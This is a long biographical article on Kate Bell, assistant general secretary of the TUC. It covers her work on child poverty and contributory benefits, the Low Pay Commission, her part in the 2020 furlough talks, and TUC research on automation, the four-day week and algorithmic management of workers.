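# Kate Bell: career in economic policy, the Trades Union Congress and AI at work

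## The TUC, and Bell's work on poverty and benefits before 2016

Kate Bell is a British policy specialist and trade union official. She is assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong. She still held the post in April 2026, when Byline Times used the looser title of deputy leader in *TUC Deputy Leader Says Labour Must Shout Louder About Workers' Rights* (2026). Bell joined the TUC in 2016 to run its economics and employment rights department and became assistant general secretary at the turn of 2022 to 2023. Before joining the TUC, she worked on child poverty and social security. She took up artificial intelligence at work later, through her job at the TUC.

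The TUC has 47 member unions. Its *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026) puts their combined membership at 5,255,499, but the figure is approximate because the entries for two unions repeat the numbers of two others, and the total includes the repeats. That is about four in five of the 6.6 million union members the TUC counted in the UK in 2025. Each union does its own bargaining with employers. The General Council, made up mostly of union representatives, runs the federation between its annual congresses. It follows legislation, lobbies ministers and coordinates industrial action where it can. Under the rules, it stays out of a union's dispute with an employer while negotiation might still settle it, unless the union asks for help. If the dispute threatens other unions' members, it may call the parties in and offer advice. It has firmer powers over disputes between unions, because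 the awards of a TUC disputes committee bind both sides. In June 2026 the General Council threatened the National Education Union with partial suspension over the recruitment of school support staff, which two such awards had restricted. The union gave way three days before the deadline.

Delegates to the annual congress elect the general secretary, who answers to the General Council and may delegate any duty but remains responsible for it. The rules do not mention an assistant general secretary, so the job seems to depend on what the general secretary delegates. According to the TUC's profile of Bell, she supports the general secretary, Paul Nowak, in leading the organisation, works with outside bodies, handles relations between unions and leads on internal matters. An earlier holder, Kay Carberry, ran finance, staffing and planning and also oversaw policy on pensions and equality, according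 to Policy Review TV's *Kay Carberry*. Departments below this level do most of the detailed policy work. Bell headed the one that led on employment rights, social and economic policy and international solidarity, according to a speaker biography from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute.

### Posts before the TUC

Bell worked for two charities, a political party and a council before 2016. The official biographies give no dates for these jobs, but the author notes on her articles show when she held some of them.

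Bell's earliest recorded post was director of policy at Gingerbread, a charity for single parents. In 2011 she was working with Jason Strelitz on a study of Labour's approach to child poverty, funded by the Webb Memorial Trust. By May 2012, when she and Gaffney published *Making a Contribution*, a pamphlet on benefits, she had left Gingerbread and was working "mainly" for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a campaigning charity, as London campaign co-ordinator. That spring she gave this title on the London School of Economics (LSE) politics blog, along with a second role as child poverty consultant to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which funds research on poverty. She had both roles in March 2013, and *The Inequality Boom*, the summer 2013 issue of the Fabian Society's magazine, *Fabian Review*, still listed her as CPAG's co-ordinator.

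Bell was an adviser on work and pensions to the Labour Party under Ed Miliband, who led it from September 2010 to May 2015. This was probably her next job. Some accounts put her remaining job, head of policy and public affairs for a local authority, before the Labour one. That order is hard to reconcile with the author notes, because both jobs would have to fit into the two years between the summer of 2013 and Miliband's resignation, unless the council job predates Gingerbread or Bell held some of these posts part-time and together. The IFS biography lists the council, then Labour, CPAG and Gingerbread. This looks like reverse date order, which would more likely place the council job between Labour and the TUC. None of the biographies names the council or gives the dates that would settle the order.

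### Child poverty and the economy

In 1999 Tony Blair promised to end child poverty within a generation. The interim target was to halve it by 2010, to 1.7 million children, but the number in 2009/10 was 2.6 million. *New Labour's record on child poverty*, which Bell and Strelitz published in May 2011, credited the party with reducing the number of children in relative poverty, which is measured against typical incomes, by 900,000, and the number below a fixed poverty line by two million. It rejected the coalition government's explanation that Labour had fallen short because it had not dealt with parents' attitudes to work. The number of workless households had fallen steadily until the recession, and half of all poor children lived with someone who had a job. Bell and Strelitz thought ministers had introduced a minimum wage and then put aside the harder question of what kinds of jobs the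 economy was producing.

The full report, *Decent Childhoods*, followed that November and made two criticisms of the Labour years. The first was that child poverty had been an "orphan policy area", cut off from decisions about the economy, with ministers reforming welfare but not work. Bell and Strelitz (2011), in *Government focus on ‘the poor’ has failed to recognize that those above…*, pointed to low and middle wages falling behind those at the top, and to a cycle of short jobs and repeat claims. Half of the men and a third of the women who made a new claim for Jobseeker's Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, had last claimed it less than six months earlier. Without tax credits, which top up low earnings, poverty among working families would have been much higher. The report therefore recommended a fairer spread of earnings, action on regional gaps in employment, and working patterns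 that left parents time for their children.

In *Forget “child poverty”; just fight for a decent childhood for all*, Bell and Strelitz also criticised the word "poverty", which they thought was useful for analysis but bad at winning support. They wanted to reach a large ambivalent group who worry about low pay, childcare costs and insecure work but do not call these things poverty, rather than people who blame the poor for being poor. Statisticians would count many of this ambivalent group as poor. To show that the line between "the poor" and everyone else was blurred, Bell and Strelitz cited research in which 3 per cent of the population were in chronic poverty, while 30 per cent had been poor at some point. They proposed replacing the old slogan with the "decent childhood", in which a child's family has financial security and the child has real opportunities and is valued.

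The economic criticism is better supported than the one about language. Bell and Strelitz argued that the campaign had failed to catch on because few people mentioned poverty when pollsters asked them to name the most important issues facing the country. But in a YouGov poll that Bell cited in the Fabian Review in 2013, 82 per cent of people said that child poverty should be a priority for any government. The word evidently did not put them off, even if they seldom thought of the subject first. Bell and Strelitz also had no test showing that "decent childhoods" would do better, and said only that it could "perhaps" inspire change.

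### Contributions and benefits

Bell moved from children to the benefit system as a whole with *Making a Contribution*, a pamphlet she wrote with Declan Gaffney, a policy consultant who had advised regional and national government. The TUC commissioned it, but published it in a series meant to stimulate debate, with a notice that the contents were not TUC policy. The pamphlet is about the contributory principle, the rule that entitlement to a benefit depends on National Insurance contributions already paid. William Beveridge made that rule central to his 1942 plan for social security, on which post-war governments built the welfare state.

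By 2012 little of it was left for people of working age. In the foreword Brendan Barber, then the TUC's general secretary, compared the terms with those of a third of a century earlier. A worker then typically paid 6.5 per cent of earnings, and the benefits could include a supplement linked to past earnings and additions for dependants. Someone with an incomplete record could still claim at a reduced rate. By 2012 the contribution was 12 per cent and most of the extras had gone. In the paper's account, workers were getting "nothing for something". Bell and Gaffney trace the cuts through legislation. A 1980 act abolished the earnings-related supplements, and in 1996 a contributory Jobseeker's Allowance lasting six months replaced an unemployment benefit that had lasted twelve. In 2008 about 9 per cent of unemployed people in the UK were receiving a contributory benefit, compared with 30 per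 cent in Germany and 90 per cent in Norway.

The rise from 6.5 to 12 per cent overstates the growth in what workers paid to the state overall because, as Bell and Gaffney explain, governments had raised National Insurance largely to cut income tax or avoid increasing it. The rise is still a fair measure of how the terms of the insurance changed.

Politicians in 2012 more often complained of the opposite problem, claimants getting something for nothing, and responded with stricter conditions. Bell and Gaffney expected that to fail. The share of people who wanted more spending on benefits fell from 55 to 27 per cent between 1987 and 2009, even though conditions had become tighter and losses to fraud had halved in the last decade of that period. They argued that a neighbour sees someone drawing a benefit, but not the earlier contributions or the usual return to work, and so relies on what politicians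 and newspapers say about scroungers. Tougher rules then confirm the neighbour's suspicion. They thought more ordinary contributors might see the system as their own if they got more back from it.

Bell and Gaffney also argued that a contributory system could raise employment. On the LSE blog, Bell gave the example of sick and disabled people whose partners worked more than 24 hours a week. From that spring, they would lose their contributory benefit after a year, some 70,000 of them at once. Those with no other support could still get a means-tested benefit, but their partner's earnings would count against it, which gave the partner less reason to work. Bell and Gaffney also calculated that if Britain matched the employment patterns of the better-performing European countries, it could roughly halve the growth by 2041 in the number of dependants per worker. Many of those countries have insurance-based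 benefits, but Bell wrote that it was not possible to "draw a direct line of causality".

Bell and Gaffney's proposals were fairly modest. The annual budget would give a prominent place to the National Insurance Fund, which receives the contributions, and ministers would have to justify any change in rates by the state of the fund. A stronger version would adjust contributions or entitlements automatically, as Sweden does with pensions. For unemployed people with a contribution record, they favoured a flat £30 top-up to Jobseeker's Allowance, which they estimated would cost about £0.22 billion a year, or 5 per cent of spending on the allowance. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, had suggested an earnings-related supplement of £132.50, repayable once the claimant found work. Bell and Gaffney estimated that this would cost just under £1 billion without the repayment, and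 surveys found almost no public support for paying more to people who had earned more. Both estimates would rise if better terms led more people to claim.

Bell and Gaffney also wanted a contributory benefit to cover parental leave. Each parent already had a right to 13 weeks of leave before a child's fifth birthday, but few could afford to take it because it was unpaid. The proposal was modelled on Belgium's "time credit", under which workers' contributions entitle them to up to a year away from work for care or training. Bell and Gaffney also wanted to bring into the contributory system about 1.5 million part-time workers who earned too little to build up a contribution record. These workers would receive partial credits, and their employers, who paid no contributions on such jobs, would begin to pay at a reduced rate of, for example, 8 per cent. The employers' exemption cost the Treasury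 about £2 billion a year, and Bell and Gaffney thought it gave employers a reason to keep hours short.

Contributory benefits leave out people who cannot build up a contribution record, such as those disabled from an early age, or lone parents and carers who have done little paid work. Beveridge's scheme had the same gaps, and Bell and Gaffney describe how means testing grew to fill them. They argue that contributions suit only one function of social security, insurance against a break in earnings. In their view, universal payments should meet the extra costs of children and disability, and a safety net must remain for anyone without a record. Job guarantees, childcare and a disability employment strategy would, they argue, help more people to build a record. In *We need to enable welfare contribution, not just enforce it*, Bell and Gaffney (2013) answered the same objection about carers.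 They pointed out that National Insurance already gives credits to people on Carer's Allowance, and argued that paid leave would make it easier to combine caring with a job.

This is a good answer for a carer who has a job to go back to, but someone who has never been able to work would still rely largely on means-tested help, which Bell and Gaffney regard as the most stigmatised part of the system. Better terms for contributors could make the contrast sharper. Bell and Gaffney acknowledged that a more contributory system was no "magic bullet".

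### Universal benefits and employment

In March 2013 Bell published *Abolishing Want in a Social State*, a paper for CPAG and the Centre for Labour and Social Studies, a left-wing think tank. Want was Beveridge's term for poverty, and he had expected it to be among the easiest of his five "giant evils" to defeat. Seventy years later 27 per cent of children and 21 per cent of working-age adults were poor, according to Bell's *It is easy to be pessimistic about the British public's willingness to…* (2013). She argued that redistribution works but is not enough alone. The countries that do best combine universal benefits with high employment, particularly among mothers, according to the summary in *Work 'key' to anti-poverty strategy*. In Britain the largest groups in poverty were people in work and couples with children. Bell wanted more childcare, a higher child benefit and lower housing costs,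 which would also help families who were not poor.

The *Fabian Review* article explains why Bell would not choose between jobs and benefits. Wages do not rise with the number of children in a family, so even a living wage will not cover the cost of raising them. Children's wellbeing also depends partly on time with their parents, which counts against a policy of full-time work for every parent.

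Bell answered two objections. The first was that universal benefits cost more at first than targeted ones, at a time of austerity. She replied that they reduce poverty more effectively in the long run and that Britain could move towards them in stages. The second was that campaigners should put all their effort into opposing the benefit cuts then being made, which would do more than anything else to determine poverty in the next few years. She thought that documenting the harm was vital, but that doing nothing else was a poor long-term strategy. Her reply on cost rests on comparisons between countries and is little help to a finance minister planning next year's budget. Bell acknowledged the constraint in the *Fabian Review*, where she wrote that the country could not afford everything at once "to the extent that we want to".

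This paper and *Making a Contribution* were published less than a year apart. They can look inconsistent, because *Making a Contribution* argues for benefits that people earn and this paper argues for benefits that everyone receives, but both oppose means testing. In Bell's account, means testing sets claimants apart from everyone else and so erodes support for helping them.

### The label "economist"

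Official sources give little support for calling Bell an economist, though work of this kind might suggest the description. The TUC's profile of her, its announcement of her promotion and her IFS biography don't mention a degree or professional qualification in any subject. None of the jobs they list is an economist's post, and her titles before 2016 were in policy, campaigning and public affairs.

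There is some evidence that Bell is an economist. From 2016 she ran a department with economics in its name, and she sat on the Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on minimum wage rates, although she was there to represent workers. *Making a Contribution* contains costings and employment projections that she and Gaffney worked out themselves. She may well have studied economics, since short biographies often leave out degrees. The public information supports calling her an economic policy specialist but doesn't establish that she is an economist.

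All the biographies also leave out the Webb Memorial Trust project and the consultancy for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. The TUC describes the Labour job only as work for the party. The UK government's biography, *Industrial Strategy Advisory Council member*, introduces Bell as one of the government's advisers on industrial policy and does not mention the Labour job.

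## Heading the TUC's economic and rights department, and promotion to assistant general secretary

Bell joined the TUC in July 2016 as head of its Economic and Social Affairs Department. She initially came "to cover a period of leave", according to *Kate Bell*, a speaker biography from the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques. The job evidently became permanent, because she ran the department until she was promoted more than six years later.

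The department covered tax and public spending, industrial policy, energy and climate change, company governance, pensions, social security and employment rights. Of these subjects, only social security had been Bell's main field before 2016. The department later took up technology at work. Its staff published research, held events and dealt with ministers, MPs, employers and think tanks.

The TUC renamed the department between June 2018, when a government announcement still used the old name, and 31 March 2020, when Bell gave evidence to MPs as head of Rights, International, Social and Economics, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). The exact date is not public. The 2016 description of the department doesn't mention international work, so the TUC may have merged two teams as well as changing the department's name. In its profile of Bell, the TUC says she joined the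 "economics, international and employment rights department" in 2016, but that looks like a later description applied to the earlier job.

The TUC credits Bell with leading three of its campaigns in these years: for a £15 minimum wage, for common ownership in the energy sector and for stronger bargaining rights. She made the case for bargaining rights in slides for the IFS, *What can we do about labour market inequality?*, citing an OECD finding that the best results for jobs, productivity and wages seemed to come where sector-wide agreements set the broad terms and left the detail to individual firms. She also wanted higher legal minimum standards, and gave the example of Ireland, which had banned most zero-hours contracts and made employers pay something to workers they called in and then sent home. In Britain, 67 per cent of workers in insecure jobs got nothing when they were off sick,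 compared with 7 per cent of those in secure jobs.

### The Low Pay Commission and the £15 campaign

From 2018 Bell also helped to set the minimum wage as a member of the Low Pay Commission, an independent body provided for by the National Minimum Wage Act 1998. The commission has nine members. In June 2018 three came from the workers' side, three came from the employers' side, and three, including the interim chair, were independent.

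The commissioners and a small secretariat gather evidence on the economy and pay by reading submissions, commissioning research and visiting workplaces around the country. In mid-October they go away for two days to negotiate the rates, aiming to help as many low-paid workers as possible without significant harm to employment or the economy. The commission then sends its recommendations to the government, which decides. *Low Pay Commission 4 x Commissioners* (2018), the notice advertising Bell's seat, called for people who could keep an independent mind, work towards consensus and "accept collective responsibility". A worker member therefore brings experience of representing low-paid people but does not sit as a TUC delegate. The work took about 16 days a year and paid £242.12 a day.

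Applications closed in October 2017, and ministers announced the result on 20 June 2018 in *Government announces new appointments to the Low Pay Commission*. Bell joined the commission alongside Simon Sapper, another worker member, and Martin McTague of the Federation of Small Businesses. Kay Carberry, the former TUC assistant general secretary, returned at the same time, so two of the three worker members had TUC backgrounds.

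Terms last three years and are renewable. According to the TUC, Bell stayed until January 2024, so the government must have extended her membership at least once. Some accounts give 17 November 2022 as the end of her term, probably by confusion with Carberry, whose term ended that day according to the government's biography. The TUC was still describing Bell as a member nearly three weeks later.

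When Bell joined the commission, the main rate was £7.83 an hour, for workers aged 25 and over. By the time she left, it had risen by a third in cash terms, to £10.42, for those aged 23 and over. The government had already accepted the commission's recommendation that workers aged 21 and over should get £11.44 from April 2024, 46 per cent more than the main rate when she joined.

In the TUC's *minimum wage must rise to £15 an hour as soon as possible*, Paul Nowak, the general secretary, called the rise to £11.44 "badly needed" but asked for £15, which was 31 per cent higher. He also praised the commission, which has business and union members, as a model for other policy. Bell was in an awkward position, since as a commissioner she shared responsibility for £11.44 and she had also led the campaign for £15. The commissioners had to choose a rate for the following April that would not cause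 significant job losses, while the campaign wanted £15 "as soon as possible" and set no year. The commissioners negotiate in private, so it is not known what Bell argued for.

In the IFS slides, Bell answered employers' usual objection, that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, by saying that opponents had claimed this before and been wrong. Under the heading "policy works!", she cited the Conservative politician Michael Howard, who predicted in the 1990s that Labour's proposed minimum wage would eliminate between 750,000 and two million jobs. She also cited the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' organisation, which argued in 1995 that even a low minimum would reduce job opportunities.

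This is a good reply to the claim that any minimum wage must cause mass unemployment. It is a weaker defence of £15, because a minimum wage that does no damage at one level might still lead to job losses at a higher one. The commission's yearly review of the evidence is a way to find the level at which job losses begin, and £15 was well above what its members were ready to recommend.

### The furlough talks

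The TUC says Bell "played a lead role in securing the furlough scheme", under which the government paid part of the wages of workers kept on but not working during the pandemic. The fullest account of the talks about the scheme is her own *Witness Statement of Kate Bell* (Bell, 2025), which sets out the sequence of events for the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 and is based partly on notes she made at the time.

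On 9 March 2020 the TUC called for a taskforce of ministers, unions and employers to design emergency support. Two days later, after the Budget, it asked for wage subsidies for short-time working, in which an employer cuts hours and the state makes up some of the lost pay. By 18 March wage subsidies were the "key demand" of a TUC report. The report also covered temporary layoffs and described a scheme that Denmark's government had just agreed with employers and unions.

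That day Rishi Sunak, then chancellor of the exchequer, spoke by telephone to Frances O'Grady, then the TUC's general secretary, with Bell on the call. Sunak was looking at the foreign schemes in the TUC's paper but saw the cost as the main obstacle. On 19 March Bell discussed details with the Treasury, including how soon a scheme could start, whether it could use National Insurance, and what job guarantees there would be. Later she went with O'Grady to a meeting between Sunak and three business organisations. Sunak outlined a temporary scheme in which the government would give cash to firms that kept their staff employed, and the money would go to the workers. O'Grady proposed that it last six months.

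Sunak announced the scheme the next day, in his speech of 20 March, *The Chancellor Rishi Sunak provides an updated statement on coronavirus*. The state would cover 80 per cent of wages, up to £2,500 a month, backdated to 1 March. Sunak promised to run the scheme for at least three months and set no limit on its total cost. In the TUC's response, O'Grady called it "a breakthrough".

The Treasury had accepted the main request but left out several others. The TUC had asked for support for short-time working, but at first furloughed workers could do no work for their employer for at least three weeks. On 31 March Bell told the Treasury Committee that this should change next. Rain Newton-Smith, the CBI's chief economist, also asked for more flexibility, and from 1 July employers could bring people back part-time. The government never guaranteed that furloughed workers would receive the full minimum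 wage. The number of people aged 16 to 24 earning less than the minimum rose from 64,000 to 423,000 in a year, according to the TUC's *Written Opening for Module 9* (2025). Employers decided whom to furlough, so workers had no remedy if their employer refused. Ministers met unions often but did not set up the standing taskforce the TUC had wanted.

The furlough scheme ran until September 2021, covered 11.7 million jobs and cost £70 billion, according to BBC News' *Covid inquiry hears impact on firms and staff*. About 8.8 million people were on it at the peak. Tim Leunig, Sunak's economic adviser at the time, estimated that the net cost was much lower, perhaps £25 billion or £26 billion, because workers paid tax on their furlough pay and firms later contributed.

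The TUC cited an estimate that furlough directly protected around four million jobs. It also noted that unemployment rose by 0.8 percentage points in the UK in 2020, compared with 6.2 in the United States. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians count workers on temporary layoff as unemployed, while British ones counted furloughed workers as employed. Even so, few people involved in the scheme dispute that it saved a very large number of jobs.

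#### Bell's part in the scheme

The best evidence from outside the TUC comes from Leunig, who testified straight after Bell at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing of *1 December 2025*. Leunig called the TUC "an excellent partner" in creating the scheme, spoke of Bell's ability and long hours, and confirmed having first heard from the TUC about a problem with the scheme's end date. Employers planning large-scale redundancies must consult staff some weeks ahead, so with furlough due to end in May, firms would have had to start sending warning letters in mid-April. Bell recalled that the government extended the scheme two days after the TUC raised the problem. A week after the extension, the TUC's *The future of the Job Retention Scheme* (2020), a letter to Sunak with Bell as the contact, asked for talks about what would happen after June.

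Other outside sources confirm the TUC's involvement but don't name Bell. Sunak thanked the TUC and the CBI in the speech announcing the scheme, and the Treasury Committee's chair, Mel Stride, said both had been "very much involved". SMK, a charity that supports campaigners, lists furlough as a success for the TUC.

In another account, the idea came from the Treasury. Leunig later became chief economist at the innovation charity Nesta. Summarising an event there, Sarah Davies wrote that he conceived the scheme on a morning commute after a text message from Sunak. Leunig told the inquiry that the model came from Germany. None of this rules out the TUC's account. The TUC had publicly asked for wage subsidies by 11 March, and Treasury staff then designed a scheme in a few days, with advice from unions and business. Bell told MPs that the TUC was giving advice and "not negotiating a deal". "Securing"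 is therefore a generous word for her role, because Sunak might well have introduced furlough anyway. But she was closely involved from the start, and the warning about redundancy notices probably saved many people from receiving one.

Bell did this work as head of a TUC department, and she attended the meetings for the TUC. She was not yet assistant general secretary, and she corrected the inquiry's counsel, who suggested that she had been. Some accounts connect the work with her seat on the Low Pay Commission, but that body advises on minimum wage rates. Leunig once called her "Dr Bell", but none of her official biographies mentions a doctorate.

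#### Preparing for another crisis

Bell and Leunig disagreed about how to prepare for the next crisis. Bell wanted the government to keep a permanent short-time working scheme ready, with agreed rules on when to use it, and to have a standing panel of ministers, unions and employers. She pointed out that unions' contact with ministers in 2020 had depended on goodwill. The TUC had 43 calls or meetings with ministers in the second quarter of that year, but five in the last quarter of 2021. Leunig thought March 2020 showed that a formal panel was unnecessary. The Treasury had put furlough together in 55 hours, and might have taken longer if it had needed to convene a panel.

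Leunig's argument is convincing for the first week of a crisis, but less so for the autumn of 2020. Furlough was due to end that October, and the government extended it only as the second lockdown arrived, after redundancy notifications had spiked. But a panel might not have prevented this. Bell admitted there had been "excessive optimism" that summer, including at the TUC, which had been calling for a different scheme to replace furlough. Her proposal for rules agreed in advance would probably have helped more, since payments could then have restarted with a new lockdown without another argument.

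They also differed over the separate scheme for self-employed people. Leunig saw no economic case for it, because the self-employed can go back to their own businesses without anyone rehiring them. Bell replied that many had not chosen self-employment, and that anyone left outside the schemes faced a large drop in income. She said that in some other countries, ordinary social security might have paid a person who lost a job about 80 per cent of their old wages. She had made a similar complaint about British benefits in 2012.

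### Promotion to assistant general secretary

The TUC announced Bell's promotion on 6 December 2022. She took up the post in the new year, when Nowak replaced O'Grady as head of the TUC. Nowak said she would play "a key role in supporting unions during this cost of living crisis".

The post had probably been vacant for more than six years when Bell was appointed. Carberry and Nowak had both held the title until 2016, when Carberry retired at the end of February and Nowak became deputy general secretary. Accounts that say Bell succeeded Nowak are therefore misleading. She may have taken on some of Nowak's work, but the job Nowak had left was deputy general secretary, a more senior post that Bell has not held. Byline Times wrongly gave her that title in 2026.

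In her new job, Bell no longer ran a policy department. She is responsible for relations between unions, presumably including recruitment disputes like the one over school support staff. She still speaks for the TUC on economic policy, and from 2023 she also worked on its artificial intelligence taskforce.

The TUC's website listed Bell as assistant general secretary in June 2026, and a listing from mid-September or later described her as Nowak's deputy. There is no sign of a successor, so she very probably still holds the post in December 2026.

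### The industrial strategy council and the Employment Rights Act

On 17 December 2024 the Labour government named Bell as one of 16 members of its new Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, which met for the first time that day. The council advises the chancellor and the business secretary on how to support the industries they think most likely to grow, and checks whether the policy is working. Its chair was Clare Barclay, a senior executive at Microsoft. Bell and Roy Rickhuss, general secretary of the Community union, were the only trade union officials among the members listed in *Government launches Industrial Strategy Advisory Council to boost growth and living standards*.

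Unions have less weight on the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council than on the Low Pay Commission, where they are one of three equal groups and the members must agree on a number. Ministers also chose the council's members directly, without the open competition that Bell had gone through in 2017. Members serve in a personal capacity, according to *Industrial Strategy Council*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2025), but Bell spoke as a union representative when she joined. She said in the Morning Star's *TUC assistant general secretary to be appointed to Industrial Strategy Advisory Council* that success "will mean rising pay for workers and thriving industries".

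Bell was more openly political in the Byline Times interview of April 2026, given after a conference of progressive parties and movements in Barcelona. She wanted ministers to do more to promote the Employment Rights Act, Labour's main law on workers' rights, and to defend it against Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, which planned to reverse it. When the interviewer pointed out that the Act had brought Labour no real gain in the polls, Bell replied that every measure in it "polls off the charts" and that the government had to keep repeating the message. But voters can like a policy and still give the party behind it little credit.

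Asked whether ministers were afraid of looking anti-business, Bell accused firms of using worries about the job market to attack the Act. She blamed those worries on American tariffs and the war on Iran. She also wanted higher taxes on bank profits, capital gains and the wealthy, and declined to give the government a mark out of ten.

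## How technology at work entered the department's research, 2017 to 2022

Bell's department began researching artificial intelligence through two older union concerns: who gains when work becomes more productive, and how much say workers have in how managers treat them. In 2017 the TUC published a paper on how unions could help shape new technology to benefit working people, according to the Future of Work Hub's *Shaping our digital future*. The TUC did much more on the subject in 2018, its 150th anniversary year.

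### Automation and the four-day week

In September 2018, when much of the public debate was about how many jobs robots would destroy, the TUC published *A future that works for working people*. The TUC was less alarmed. It expected technology to change many jobs and create others, and thought the harder question was how to divide the extra wealth. The paper dealt mainly with robots and with software for particular tasks, and quoted an academic's forecast that human-level AI would perhaps not arrive this century.

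The argument for a four-day week starts from output per hour. If new machines raise it by a quarter, a worker can produce in four days what used to take five. The employer can keep the five-day week and take the extra output as profit, or share it with the worker as higher pay. Alternatively, the worker can work four days for the same weekly wage. In 2016, the German railway Deutsche Bahn offered staff a small version of this choice under an agreement with the transport union EVG: a pay rise, an hour less work a week or six more days of holiday.

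In the TUC's view, bargaining power decides who gains from new technology. Average weekly hours in Britain fell from 62 in 1868 to about 32 in 2018, and unions campaigned for shorter hours throughout that period. But unions were much weaker by 2018 than a generation earlier, with collective agreements covering 26 per cent of workers in 2016, down from more than 70 per cent in 1979. The TUC also acknowledged that part of the fall in average hours came from more women taking part-time jobs, so the figures overstate how much full-time workers' hours fell.

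The polling company GQR surveyed 2,145 working people in Great Britain for the report in July and August 2018. Of these, 51 per cent feared that managers and shareholders would hoard the benefits of new technology. The TUC announced that 81 per cent wanted to reduce working time in the future and 45 per cent chose a four-day week. The report described four days as the choice of "most people", but it was only the most popular answer.

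The question also made the choice easy, because GQR asked people to imagine a future in which machines had made Britain much richer and "we could fulfil all our needs with less work". The answers show what people would like to do with a gain that had already arrived, but reveal little about what they would give up for shorter hours. Official figures in the same report give a better idea of that. Ten million people wanted to work fewer hours, but a much smaller number, well over three million, would have accepted less pay in return.

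#### Bell's article

In March 2019, Bell argued for a four-day week under her own name in *I'm taking Friday off—permanently*, an article for the journal International Politics and Society that Social Europe republished. She wrote that people had begun to associate automation with higher productivity as well as lost jobs, and that there were choices about how to share the benefits. She argued that workers had won the eight-hour day and the weekend by campaigning, and that a four-day week was the next step.

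Bell also argued for shorter hours because phones and zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, had made it harder to separate work from free time. More than half of the workers on such contracts had lost a shift at less than a day's notice. She pointed to recent union successes, including an agreement with Royal Mail to cut the working week from 39 hours to 35 by 2022.

Bell used an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could make the UK economy up to 10 per cent larger by 2030. The article gives this as £20 billion, evidently a slip for £200 billion, the figure Bell gave MPs the following month. Even a 10 per cent gain would not be enough for a four-day week. If all of it came from higher output per hour, and workers took all of it as time off, a five-day week would shrink by slightly less than half a day. Other productivity growth could make up the rest, but workers would have to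 forgo real pay rises in the meantime. The TUC wanted both higher pay and shorter hours. Giving up pay rises would be a hard choice for workers, since 75 per cent of those in the GQR poll said higher pay would do most to improve their working lives, and only about a third said shorter hours.

#### The missing productivity gain

Ian Brinkley of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), the professional body for human resources managers, raised a more basic objection when he and Bell gave evidence to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee on 30 April 2019. He thought a four-day week was feasible in principle, but told MPs that productivity had not grown over the past decade, despite plenty of new technology, and that without growth "you have nothing to share" (transcript, *Automation and the future of work*, 2019).

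Bell and the TUC had both acknowledged the problem. Bell wrote of a "profound productivity slump" in her article, and the TUC admitted in its report that the forecasts looked out of line with recent experience. The TUC attributed this to Britain investing too little. In 2015 Britain had 10 industrial robots for every million hours worked, compared with 133 in Germany and 167 in Japan. If that was the cause, more investment would produce a gain to share. Brinkley also expected more automation to raise productivity, but his account of the previous decade suggests that buying technology is not enough.

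Some campaigners try to avoid the problem by arguing that shorter hours make people more productive, which would offset part of the cost of a four-day week. Tony Dundon, an academic on the same panel, said this had happened in other countries. Brinkley replied that the CIPD had found it very difficult to demonstrate, either in individual workplaces or across an economy. The TUC's case is therefore much stronger as a claim about how to divide future growth than as a plan for the next few years. The TUC itself set a modest timetable, calling the four-day week an ambition for the twenty-first century.

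Bell told MPs that the outcome depended on policy. She wanted a "future of work commission" of government, employers and unions, and cited a two-year consultation in Germany. She gave retail as an example of poor planning. She said someone from the technology sector had told her that the move to online sales was visible ten years earlier, but that nobody had prepared for the effect on high streets or made sure that the new warehouse jobs were good ones. The committee later urged the government to bring workers and employers together to manage automation, and the TUC welcomed the recommendation.

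Rachel Reeves, the committee's chair and later chancellor, could not see how automation would raise wages in care work, where machines can replace few people. Bell began her answer by saying that the government largely determines care workers' pay through its spending, and that it says it cannot afford more. On that reasoning, productivity gains elsewhere could raise care workers' pay through taxation, but only if ministers chose to spend the revenue on it.

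### Monitoring and algorithmic management

The TUC was already studying how employers used technology to control staff. Algorithmic management is the use of software, including AI, to hire, monitor, schedule, assess, discipline or dismiss workers. The TUC's *Technology managing people* (2020) gave the well-known example of Amazon's warehouses, taken from the Financial Times. Staff carried handheld devices that directed them to the next shelf, showed them what to pick up and measured their speed. Former workers said the devices showed how far ahead of or behind target the workers were, and that managers could send messages telling them to hurry.

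The TUC found the term in *Humans as a Service*, a 2018 book by the legal scholar Jeremias Prassl about gig-economy platforms, and argued that ordinary employers now used the platforms' methods. One worker told the TUC that software had triggered a review of their sick leave without considering doctors' notes. A union representative reported that software had selected people for redundancy with no human involvement.

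#### The 2018 survey

The research company BritainThinks held focus groups and interviews in London, Birmingham, Manchester and Bristol for the TUC's 2018 report *I'll be watching you*, and used them to design an online survey. It surveyed 2,100 adults in May 2018 and put the questions about their own workplaces to the 1,099 who were in work. Of these, 56 per cent thought their employer was probably monitoring them. About half believed their employer monitored email, 24 per cent believed it used location tracking and 15 per cent believed it used facial recognition. Only 38 per cent thought they could challenge monitoring that made them uncomfortable.

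These figures measure what workers believed, which may differ from what employers did. In a BritainThinks poll two years later, only 1 per cent said they had experienced facial recognition used to judge things like mood. That question was narrower, since an employer might use facial recognition just to open doors, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the 15 per cent as a count of systems in use.

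#### The 2020 study

*Technology managing people*, published in November 2020, drew on online surveys and a poll. The TUC ran the surveys from July to September, and unions circulated them to their members. Responses came from 940 workers and 118 union representatives. Most of the workers belonged to unions, and far more came from education than from any other sector, so the TUC warned that the results were not representative. It also commissioned BritainThinks to run a representative poll of 2,133 workers in England and Wales.

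In the TUC's survey, 22 per cent of workers who answered the question had experienced technology that made or informed decisions about absence. The figure was 14 per cent for allocating work and 3 per cent for ending someone's employment or withdrawing their work. The wording covered much ordinary office software as well as AI. Only 5 per cent said they would trust AI to make decisions about them at work.

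When the TUC asked workers whether their employer might be using such tools without their knowledge, 89 per cent said yes or were not sure. The TUC concluded that the technology was very likely far more common than its results suggested. That may be right, because an applicant can't easily tell whether software is analysing a video interview. But workers can also suspect software that their employer isn't using. One worker believed a computer was forcing annual performance ratings into a fixed pattern, but admitted to having "no proof of machine involvement".

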